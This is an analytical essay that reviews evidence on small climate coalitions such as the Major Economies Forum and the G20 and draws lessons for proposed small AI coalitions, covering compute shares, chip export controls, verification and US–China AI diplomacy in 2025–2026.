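Falkner, Nasiritousi and Reischl sorted groups by how they are supposed to work. "Normative" clubs rally countries behind a goal, such as the Powering Past Coal Alliance's goal of ending coal power. "Bargaining" clubs bring powerful countries together to settle their differences, and "transformational" clubs are the strict kind that Nordhaus proposed. The researchers consider normative clubs easy to create but prone to empty promises, because a government can sign up to a target 30 years away and leave its successors to meet it. Bargaining clubs tend to agree on whatever their least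 willing member will accept, because they choose members for their power rather than their ambition. The researchers put the forum in this category and found that it had reached no agreement on emission cuts.

They cite Andresen for that finding. Hovi and colleagues also rely on Andresen, and on Weischer and colleagues, while van Asselt cites Happaerts and Bruyninckx. Much of the published case against the forum is therefore based on two short studies, which appeared before the Paris Agreement and could not cover the 2015 meetings where the forum's members discussed many of the agreement's main features.

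One of the verdicts also became harsher as others repeated it. Hovi and colleagues report that Weischer and colleagues found the 17 groups to be little more than forums for political dialogue. But in their own summary, Weischer and colleagues put some of the groups in a separate category for joint projects and said that these helped to reduce emissions.

### Dialogue

Critics and defenders of small groups are closer than they seem on whether the groups improved dialogue. Todd Stern, the former American negotiator, valued the major economies' meetings because they allowed conversations that larger meetings did not. Critics who call the forum a discussion club partly agree with him, but the two sides disagree over how much a discussion is worth if it produces no joint decision.

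Stern's view is plausible, since the forum's meeting in July 2015 gave other governments five months' notice of the American terms for the Paris Agreement. But nearly all the evidence about the quality of these conversations comes from participants. Those interviewed by Happaerts and Bruyninckx were less impressed than Stern, and complained that too little information came out of the meetings, even for them.

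The evidence on technical groups is more consistent. Unger finds that existing clubs are good at raising awareness, training officials and drawing attention to neglected subjects. She cites Yu and colleagues, who describe the Clean Energy Ministerial mainly as a source of information and technical help for governments making policy.

### Commitments

Small groups have made many promises, but few are precise. Unger cites a 2023 study in which Forner and Díaz examined 93 climate alliances and found that very concrete or numerical goals were rare. Only a minority of the alliances tried to get their members to adopt national targets or policies.

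Even a fairly definite promise may require little of the countries that make it. Van Asselt notes that nine G20 members, including China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, responded to the 2009 promise on fossil fuel subsidies by reporting that they had none to remove.

That promise may have had more effect outside the G20. Two months later, the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group made a similar one, and in 2010 New Zealand and several other countries outside the G20 formed a group to campaign for subsidy reform. Even Lang, who saw no real reform inside the G20, considered the promise a catalyst for action elsewhere, according to Happaerts and Bruyninckx. An assessment of members' compliance alone would miss any such effect.

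The political scientist Florentine Koppenborg compared the membership, obligations, compliance, member benefits and role in the wider climate system of six clubs that aim to phase out fossil fuels or their emissions. According to TUM's *New publication by Dr Florentine Koppenborg*, she rated the Global Methane Pledge as potentially the most effective because it was easy to join, had demanding obligations and covered a large share of the emissions concerned. However, methane emissions were still above their 2020 level in 2026, and Unger reports that few members had concrete plans four years after the pledge's launch.

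### Emissions

None of these reviews identifies a substantial cut in emissions that a group of major emitters clearly caused, partly because few researchers have been able to look for one. Unger finds that most studies lack the data to make more than general judgements about emissions.

A group's membership can also give a misleading picture of its effect. According to Unger, Koppenborg found that most members of the Powering Past Coal Alliance burned no coal for energy when they joined or had nearly stopped. Their low coal use was a reason they joined, so it cannot be credited to the alliance.

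A modest effect would be very hard to detect. If the forum had lowered its members' fossil carbon dioxide emissions by 1%, the reduction would be about 0.3 billion tonnes a year at today's levels. In 2014, projections of China's emissions alone under its existing policies differed by as much as 2 billion tonnes a year, so comparing forecasts with actual emissions could not detect an effect that small. The reviews therefore give good reason to doubt that small groups transformed emission trends, but they cannot show that the groups had no effect.

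### Whether small groups weakened the UN talks

Many governments suspected that President Bush's Major Economies Meetings were meant to undermine the Kyoto Protocol. Happaerts and Bruyninckx report that this suspicion eased after Obama relaunched the meetings as the Major Economies Forum, with much the same members. Outsiders were evidently judging the host's intentions as well as the size of the group.

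In *Does Institutional Proliferation Undermine Cooperation?*, Rowan (2021) tested the suspicion more generally, using data on 63 climate institutions and on countries' emission targets under the Paris Agreement. A government may join another institution because it finds the UN talks too slow, or because it wants to slow them down. If the second motive were more common, countries that joined more institutions should have had weaker targets. Rowan found no overall relationship between membership and the strength of targets. Countries in institutions that help with implementation had more ambitious targets, though ambitious governments also have more use for that help.

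This is reassuring, but it covers only one kind of harm. Small groups might also use up negotiators' time or damage trust, which a study of targets would not necessarily show. Some of Falkner, Nasiritousi and Reischl's interviewees feared that a strict club would distract from the UN talks, encourage protectionism or prompt countries to set up rival clubs. One was enthusiastic about a small group if it covered 80% of world emissions. These were mostly opinions about a club that did not exist, so they are poor evidence of what the forum or the G20 had done.

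The best-documented damage from a small group occurred inside a COP, when Denmark's closed meeting of leaders at Copenhagen gave several governments a reason to reject the result. The forum's meetings openly left decisions to the UN and never caused a comparable dispute.

### The dispute over legitimacy

Defenders of small groups do not usually deny that the UN talks have more legitimacy. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2015) agrees but argues that the UN setting has also given governments an excuse for inaction. It favours small groups that can expand and connect with one another alongside the UN talks. Patrick credits informal groups with speed, flexibility and room to experiment. On this view, outsiders lose little when a few countries act first, and they may gain a better climate.

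Jeffrey McGee, who had studied the Asia-Pacific Partnership, was less willing to accept this trade-off. Happaerts and Bruyninckx cite his later work with Sylvia Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen as arguing that lack of legitimacy is one of the main disadvantages of small groups. Robyn Eckersley's objection is more fundamental. Falkner, Nasiritousi and Reischl place her among researchers who see the unequal distribution of power and resources, rather than free-riding, as the central climate problem. If that is right, a meeting of the most powerful emitters gives still more control to the countries that already have most of it. Her own proposed council therefore reserved places for the most vulnerable countries.

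Developing-country governments have been divided over small groups, as they were over the Copenhagen Accord. Venezuela and Bolivia rejected the accord, while Lesotho and Grenada supported it. Happaerts and Bruyninckx find that rising powers like small groups because they gain more say in world affairs. The same groups sideline other developing countries. The forum, for example, admitted small island states only as guests.

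Mattias Hjerpe and Naghmeh Nasiritousi asked 1,500 participants at the 2013 and 2014 COPs which forums outside the UN climate convention were important for tackling climate change effectively, and received 922 responses. ScienceNordic's *Is the UN too slow to tackle climate change?* reports that 43% of government representatives and 32% of those from non-governmental organisations named large UN-led forums. Groups such as the G7 and G20 were more popular with North American and European officials than with others. Commenting on the survey in *Towards minilateralism* (2015), Falkner pointed out that participants agreed very little on what could replace the UN talks.

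The article's main finding, that support for smaller initiatives was growing, is weak evidence of support for major-emitter groups. Between the two conferences, support rose from 1% to 10% for local forums and from 5% to 13% for national ones, but neither category includes the G20 or the Major Economies Forum. Harriet Bulkeley, a geographer at Durham University, was not surprised that people attending a UN conference favoured UN forums.

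A newer study has the same limitation. *Reform preferences of key actors in the UNFCCC process* (Linköping University, 2026) describes a survey experiment with government delegates and observers who had attended COP29 in Baku in 2024. Participants broadly supported more transparency and more attention to carrying out existing decisions, but they were less keen to change the consensus rule. Frustration with that rule is one of the main arguments for small groups, yet many of the people who work under it apparently prefer it to the alternatives. They answered two years before a few governments used the rule to keep fossil fuels out of the Antalya Pact.

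Exclusion matters more as a group becomes more effective. If a group goes beyond discussion and writes trade rules, countries outside it may have to follow them anyway. Unger gives the example of the steel and aluminium arrangement that the United States and the EU negotiated between 2021 and 2024 but did not conclude. A shared definition of clean steel could have become a world standard because both markets are so large, and exporters in poorer countries would have had to meet it without having a say in it.

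Admitting more countries makes a group more representative but slower. The G7's Climate Club has grown to 46 members, partly because Germany recruited developing countries to make it more representative. Members of the Climate and Clean Air Coalition told Unger and her colleagues that agreeing on common objectives had become harder as the coalition grew. It now has 223 members, many of which are not governments.

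### Working out what the groups caused

Nobody can observe how the Paris conference would have gone without the Major Economies Forum or the joint announcement that Obama and Xi made in November 2014. Other factors were pushing governments in the same direction, including cheaper renewable energy, domestic politics and the UN's own timetable. Researchers can still narrow the range of plausible answers, and some kinds of evidence help more than others.

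Drafts are most useful for testing claims about wording. The Paris Agreement contains the phrase "different national circumstances", which Obama and Xi had used a year earlier, and its negotiators are very unlikely to have arrived at it independently. Drafts are less useful for tracing broad ideas such as self-chosen targets, which governments were discussing in several places at once. To test the forum's influence on those ideas, a researcher could compare each government's written proposals to the UN before and after a forum meeting. If the governments that attended changed their positions while similar governments that stayed away did not, the meeting would be a likely cause.

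Interviews, unlike drafts, can reveal why a government changed its mind. But negotiators have reason to exaggerate their own importance, so accounts from both sides are much more convincing than an account from one. Most of the detailed published accounts of the US–China talks come from Americans. Falkner, Nasiritousi and Reischl interviewed people from 18 countries, but none from China. Testimony or records from Chinese officials would be the best way to find out whether American pressure changed China's 2014 target or only its announcement date.

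The timing of pledges can rule out some explanations, but it is weaker evidence of influence. The 2014 announcement cannot have prompted the EU's target, for example, because the EU's came first. *From Gridlock to Ratchet* (Rowan, 2025) found that countries strengthened their targets more for the 2021 Glasgow conference if their closest political partners had submitted strong ones under the Paris Agreement. This sequence fits the idea that governments respond to each other's efforts, but close partners often have similar politics and might have raised their targets anyway. Rowan credits the Paris Agreement with encouraging this response, so the finding supports the UN process at least as much as small groups.

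NewClimate Institute's *Methodological Annex* (2026) describes how its analysts compared the ambition, circumstances and progress of countries that had signed international initiatives with those of countries that had not. This is more informative than counting signatures, but it has the same weakness as the coal example, because countries that plan to act are more likely to sign. A better test would compare how countries' policies changed after they joined with changes in similar countries that stayed out.

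Periods when a group stops meeting also help show whether it is needed. The parties to the Paris Agreement settled its reporting rules in 2018, while the forum was dormant. The forum was evidently not necessary for settling those rules, although small-group diplomacy continued in the Ministerial on Climate Action.

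## What the climate record suggests for small AI coalitions

Artificial intelligence looks like a better subject for a small coalition than the climate because very few countries can build the most advanced systems. Developers need compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, most compute is in the United States, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. If the governments that control these resources agreed on rules, other countries would find the rules hard to avoid.

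### Proposals and critics

Supporters of a small AI coalition disagree about whether China should belong to it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead one together. Members would limit the number of calculations anyone could use to train a model, and track chips to check that developers complied. They would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The paper acknowledges that governments lack the political will for such an agreement.

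Other proposals would use the coalition to compete with China. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. At a G7 lunch in France in June 2026, Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, Amodei wanted members to share access to advanced models and to trade in chips without China. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead. Sam Altman of OpenAI instead suggested an international forum on testing standards. The governments made no commitments.

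Some researchers would start a coalition without either of the two leading countries. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) argues that mid-sized economies, many of them European, could build competitive models if they pooled their compute. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, favours partnerships in which each country contributes its particular strengths. But five American technology companies expected to spend a combined $700 billion or more in 2026, much of it on AI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* concludes that no coalition of middle powers could match that. Such a coalition might still build a good model, but it could not set rules for American companies.

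Critics object to leaving countries out. Jordan Ryan's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, published by the Toda Peace Institute, responds to an essay in which Amodei proposed such a coalition. Ryan points out that the dangers Amodei describes, such as biological weapons designed with AI, would not stop at the coalition's borders. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* reverses Naím's definition and recommends involving "the largest number of stakeholders needed to deliver an effective outcome". *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes a worldwide treaty on principles with separate protocols for urgent problems, following the structure of the UN climate convention and its Kyoto Protocol.

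Many writers on AI governance take nuclear weapons as their model, as *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes, but a few have compared AI with climate change. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who has spent most of their career on climate, contrasts the world's billions of emitters with AI's handful of leading laboratories and "a dozen or two states that matter". The essay suggests that having fewer actors might make AI the easier problem, but that AI's large benefits make restraint much harder to argue for. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that AI develops faster than climate change and has more immediate consequences for competition between countries.

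These comparisons are mostly about treaties, campaigns and incentives, so the lessons for AI from the Major Economies Forum, the G20 and the US–China climate deals are largely inferences.

### Counting the necessary countries

The latest estimates of each country's share of AI compute come from Epoch AI, a research group that uses customs records to estimate where AI chips go. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports Epoch AI's finding that the United States has acquired 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022, and 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026. China has about 10% of the compute but about 18% of the chips, because its chips are less powerful on average.

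The table applies the same coverage method to AI compute as to emissions.

| | Fossil CO2, 2024 | AI compute acquired since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest share | China, 33.1% | United States, 72% |
| Members needed for 50% | 3 | 1 |
| Members needed for 75% | 11 | 2 |
| Most the others could cover without China | 63.6% | 90% |
| Most the others could cover without the United States | 85.0% | 28% |
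| Indispensable at 75% | China | United States |

A climate coalition can reach 75% coverage without the United States but not without China. The reverse is true for an AI coalition, so by this measure coverage is not an obstacle for a US-led group that excludes China.

A tenth of the world's compute is enough for China to build very advanced models, even though that share looks small in the table. Stanford HAI puts total capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on one of Nvidia's AI chips, so China's share would be roughly 1.7 million. Elon Musk's company xAI trained Grok 4, one of the leading models of 2025, on a cluster of about 200,000 chips. By contrast, a country with a tenth of the world's emissions can't cause dangerous warming by itself.

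Companies own most of this compute. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A US law that applied to these five companies would therefore cover more compute than every other country has. In climate policy, too, domestic decisions explained most of what the United States and China did, far more than their joint announcements did.

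Choosing members by chip production gives a different list. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the leading chips, so any coalition that wants to control their supply needs Taiwan. China objects when other governments treat Taiwan as a state, so a coalition with both as equal members would be very hard to arrange.

### Chips and models as club benefits

No group can withhold a stable climate from outsiders, so designers of climate clubs had to add tariffs on non-members or benefits for members. An AI coalition could refuse to sell chips to outsiders or give them access to its models. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that uses this power. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of advanced AI, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. *International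 Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a similar plan by Robert Trager and colleagues, under which certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states.

The climate record supports the case for an AI coalition that restricts trade with non-members. The Kigali Amendment's coming ban on such trade helped persuade American chemical companies to lobby for ratification. Restricting trade in advanced chips could give countries a stronger reason to join, because chips are much harder to replace than refrigerants.

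However, the threat of withholding chips works on countries that buy them, and it would be hard to use against the United States, which largely controls who may have them. Taiwan could in theory withhold chips from American companies, but it depends on the United States for its defence. An AI coalition would therefore need an American government that already wanted rules, just as the simulated climate clubs needed founders willing to bear costs from the start.

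Members would also have to trust that their access to American models would last. On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models because of a security concern, and the company disabled them worldwide to comply, so America's allies lost access too. Amodei proposed his coalition five days later. Chinese officials had long doubted whether American climate promises would survive an election, and an ally that accepted burdensome AI rules in return for access could have similar doubts.

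A chip ban may also weaken over time. Nordhaus's tariff costs a country money as long as it stays outside the club, but a country that learns to make its own chips escapes the ban. Stanford HAI reports that Huawei, a Chinese company, supplies a small but growing share of the world's AI compute.

Chips are also a risky reward for joining. A climate club that gives new members cheap solar panels cuts emissions, while an AI coalition that gives them chips creates more places where somebody could build a dangerous model. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem with safety research, the "safety-capability paradox". Better tools for understanding how a model works, for example, may make it easier to supervise but also help developers build a more powerful one. Governments may therefore hesitate to share such research with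 rivals.

### When one absent country matters more

The damage from climate change depends on the sum of everyone's emissions. If a country with 2% of emissions refuses to cut them while every other country halves its own, global emissions fall by 49% instead of 50%. Some of the dangers of AI depend more on the least careful developer, because one accident or one stolen model could harm everybody.

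An example with invented numbers shows when this difference matters. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If nine of them become ten times safer and the tenth does nothing, the chance falls to 1.9%, a drop of about 80%. Similarly, if nine of ten equal emitters cut their emissions by 90%, total emissions fall by 81%. One absent developer therefore does no more harm than one absent emitter, provided it is no more careless than the others were before they improved.

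Now suppose the tenth developer has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. The total risk starts at 13.2% and falls only to 5.9% when the other nine become ten times safer. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the developer outside the agreement.

Coverage measured in compute can therefore be misleading. A coalition with 90% of the world's compute might cover far less than 90% of the danger if the remaining developers take more risks. Its own rules could make this worse by driving developers to places with lighter rules, a risk Blomquist and colleagues call "regulatory flight". Factories sometimes move to escape climate rules too, but their emissions at least show up in another country's total.

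Only some AI problems depend on the least careful developer. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish three ways of providing a public good, and a similar, earlier list from AI Impacts (2016) also includes mutual restraint. The table combines the two lists, and its last column is an inference from the definitions.

| What the result depends on | Example outside AI | AI example | Could a small group provide it? |
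|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's combined effort | Cutting emissions | Developing common safety standards | Mostly, if it includes the main developers |
| The weakest participant | Controlling infectious disease | Basic safety and monitoring wherever developers work | Only if nobody capable of causing serious harm stays out |
| The single best effort | Deflecting an asteroid | A breakthrough in proving that a system is safe | Yes; one country might be enough |
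| Everyone holding back | Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons | Limiting the size of training runs | Only if every country able to exceed the limit joins |

A small group is thus most promising for safety research and common standards, as long as it publishes the results, and least promising for limits on AI training if it leaves out China.

### How quickly the membership would age

China took 19 years to go from a fifth of the world's fossil carbon dioxide emissions to a third. AI compute is growing much faster, by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. At that rate, a country that had 10% of the world's AI compute and bought nothing more would have less than 1% two years later.

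The national shares have nevertheless been fairly steady, because the United States has kept buying. Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters in May 2025, compared with 15% for China. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 China will have about 15% of AI compute, Europe 5% and the rest of the world outside the United States 11%. That would leave the United States with 69%, so two members would still be enough to reach 75%.

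The compute that a dangerous model requires is likely to change much more. Stanford HAI reports that a small model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, performs comparably to Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Its developers did this by selecting and cleaning their data more carefully. The comparison covers only some abilities, but it shows that better methods can substitute for a great deal of size.

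Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability takes 100,000 chips today, and better methods halve that number every year. After three years, 12,500 chips would be enough, and many more countries and companies could afford them. The coalition would have to keep lowering its limit and admitting new members. Climate negotiators do not face this problem, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does not become more harmful as engineers improve their methods. The researchers who proposed the US–China agreement on superintelligence also expect technical progress to make it less effective.

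Open-weight models spread AI even to countries with little compute. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify a copy, and no government can recall it. The best of these models are Chinese and only some months behind the leading American ones. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China is using open-source AI to court other countries. A coalition that offers access to American models as a reward for following its rules must therefore compete with free models that are slightly weaker.

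China's cheap solar panels also reached countries that had no agreement with it, which clearly helped the climate. The spread of open-weight models is harder to judge, because it gives useful technology to poorer countries but also to careless or malicious users.

### Checking that members comply

Governments compile their own emissions inventories, which can be years out of date. But outsiders can estimate a country's emissions from its fuel use, and moderate errors do not ruin an agreement. If a member underreports its emissions by 5%, the climate is slightly worse off than the other members believe.

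Outsiders can count AI chips in a similar way. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the last stage of manufacture, so customs records show where most of them go. The largest data centres are also hard to hide. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that Epoch AI counted more than 60 very large AI data centres in operation or under construction in July 2026, only three of them in China.

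A chip count does not show how the chips are used, since the same data centre can run a model for customers one week and train a new one the next. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews several international proposals and finds that they depend on tools that are not yet good enough for regulators, such as chips that meter their own use and mathematical proof that a developer followed the rules. But the US–China superintelligence proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, according to its designers. The disagreement may be partly about methods, since tracking chips and inspecting buildings require less new technology than chips that meter their own use.

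An AI agreement would also leave inspectors less room for error. If they missed 5% of a country's emissions, they would still have a fair picture of its effect on the climate, but if they missed 5% of its chips, those chips might be enough to train a dangerous model.

Inspection is also politically difficult. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that neither the United States nor China can currently take the steps needed to make an agreement verifiable, because the political damage would be too great. Copenhagen is somewhat encouraging, because China accepted some international checking there after long resistance. But inspectors at an AI laboratory might learn how its best models work, whereas inspectors at a power station learn little that a rival could use. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) suggests that rivals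 could begin with research on verification methods and shared protocols. It seems sensible to start this work before there is a treaty, since the US–China dispute over climate reporting took years to settle.

### Rivalry over the subject itself

John Kerry could tell Chinese leaders that climate was not a geostrategic weapon, although they did not agree to keep it separate from other disputes. Nobody could make that argument about AI. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of the Pax Silica supply-chain group, has called the AI race "a fundamental struggle for the architecture of the 21st century", according to the Hudson Institute.

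China's suspension of climate talks with the United States over Taiwan in 2022 is a more worrying precedent for AI, because Taiwan makes the chips AI uses. A similar crisis could stop AI talks and also threaten the chip supply that a coalition would rely on for its influence. Interrupting talks might also matter more for AI than for climate. American and Chinese climate policy continued without the meetings in 2022, but a channel for AI emergencies is useful only if officials answer during one.

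There are some reasons for optimism. The American and Chinese presidents met in November 2026 even though Washington had just tightened its restrictions on advanced chips for China, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The climate working group similarly survived Biden's tariff increases in 2024. AI rivals would also each like to limit what the other builds, a motive for agreement that climate negotiators mostly lacked. The United States and the Soviet Union signed nuclear weapons agreements for this reason during their arms race.

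The essay comparing the two fields warns against dismissing China, which many climate campaigners saw as deliberately obstructive after Copenhagen but which later built most of the world's solar panels. The warning is fair, but China's solar production is little evidence in favour of small groups, since China expanded it for domestic reasons. The closest equivalent in AI would be safety rules that the Chinese government adopted to protect itself, regardless of what the United States did.

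### AI diplomacy in 2025 and 2026

Governments have already formed several small groups on AI, or put AI on the agenda of existing ones. Each has a rough counterpart in climate diplomacy.

| AI effort | Closest climate counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| US–China AI dialogue and incident channel | The US–China working group on climate | No targets, and no wider treaty for the two countries to shape |
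| Pax Silica | The Asia-Pacific Partnership | China belonged to the climate group; Pax Silica aims to reduce dependence on it |
| AI at the G20 in 2026 | The G20's climate promises | The United States wants to promote AI, but wanted less on climate |
| Proposed coalition of democracies | The G7's Climate Club | Could deny outsiders chips and models, but does not yet exist |

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). By September, AI chips that Washington had licensed for sale to China were still not reaching China. Officials held a first AI dialogue shortly before Xi's visit to Washington that month, although Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails, as Roytburg reports. After the visit, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents.

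The announcement left out most of what officials would need to use the channel. Neither side had explained which incidents would count or what it would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also published different names for the talks. The White House said they had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it "AI" throughout. China's account of the leaders' talks also mentioned joint work to prevent the misuse of AI, according to Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*.

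According to BigGo Finance, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had also discussed superintelligence, but not how to define it.

So far this is much less like the 2014 joint announcement than the 2021 Glasgow declaration, which Joanna Lewis called an agreement to hold more meetings. In 2014, each government published a target, and both knew that the Paris conference would follow a year later, where their wording could be used in a wider agreement. Governments are not negotiating a worldwide treaty on advanced AI.

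The incident channel has no real climate counterpart. Military crisis communication is a closer model, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on it. A channel like this could be useful without targets because it is meant to stop a misunderstanding from getting worse.

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other things AI depends on. On 15 November 2026, it signed a new declaration in San Francisco with Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Australia and the United Kingdom. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the ten countries proposed five working groups but left open how they would carry out their commitments. The State Department said in March that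 it intended to provide $250 million, but it is unclear how much of this it has spent.

The Asia-Pacific Partnership also relied on voluntary commitments and a similar sum of public money, about $200 million, and its small budget was one reason it achieved so little. Pax Silica has more to offer its members, because they control important parts of the chip supply chain, and it has grown since its first summit. According to Asia Times, the United Arab Emirates attended that summit without signing, and India was not included.

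Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, is among the ten signatories of Pax Silica. Its five working groups cover innovation policy, the adoption of AI, supply chains, industrial sites and technology security. None is specifically about making advanced AI safe, so Pax Silica could serve as a base for a rule-making coalition but is not yet one itself.

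The United States has made technology one of its three themes for the G20's Miami summit, with the aim of "supporting super intelligence and digital innovation that benefits everyone", according to Global Governance Media's summit publication. The Lowy Institute reports that ministers had already agreed in September on the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies, along with initiatives on AI adoption, workers' skills and intellectual property. These subjects mainly concern the spread of AI. Members may well keep such promises, but keeping them can mean little. After New Delhi, for example, the G20 received a perfect score for holding "further discussions" on AI.

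The host has again shaped the agenda, this time at the G20. The leaders' declaration from Johannesburg in 2025 treated AI largely as a tool for inclusive development, and the United States took no part in it, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. The United States is hosting in 2026 and has excluded South Africa. China is still included, and Xi's article for the summit publication calls for "just, equitable" AI governance.

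China has meanwhile founded its own group. When Xi opened an AI conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, he presented a China-led cooperation body aimed at developing countries, according to The Global's *The politics of inevitability* (2026). The article describes a contest between rival models of governance, in which Pax Silica makes access to compute depend on political alignment. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar split, although the UN's AI forum is making progress.

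Critics of Naím's essay warned in 2009 that small groups might become rival blocs. This did not happen to the main climate forums, which nearly always included both the United States and China. In AI, the two countries each now lead a group that does not include the other, so a government that dislikes one group's rules can turn to the other group for technology.
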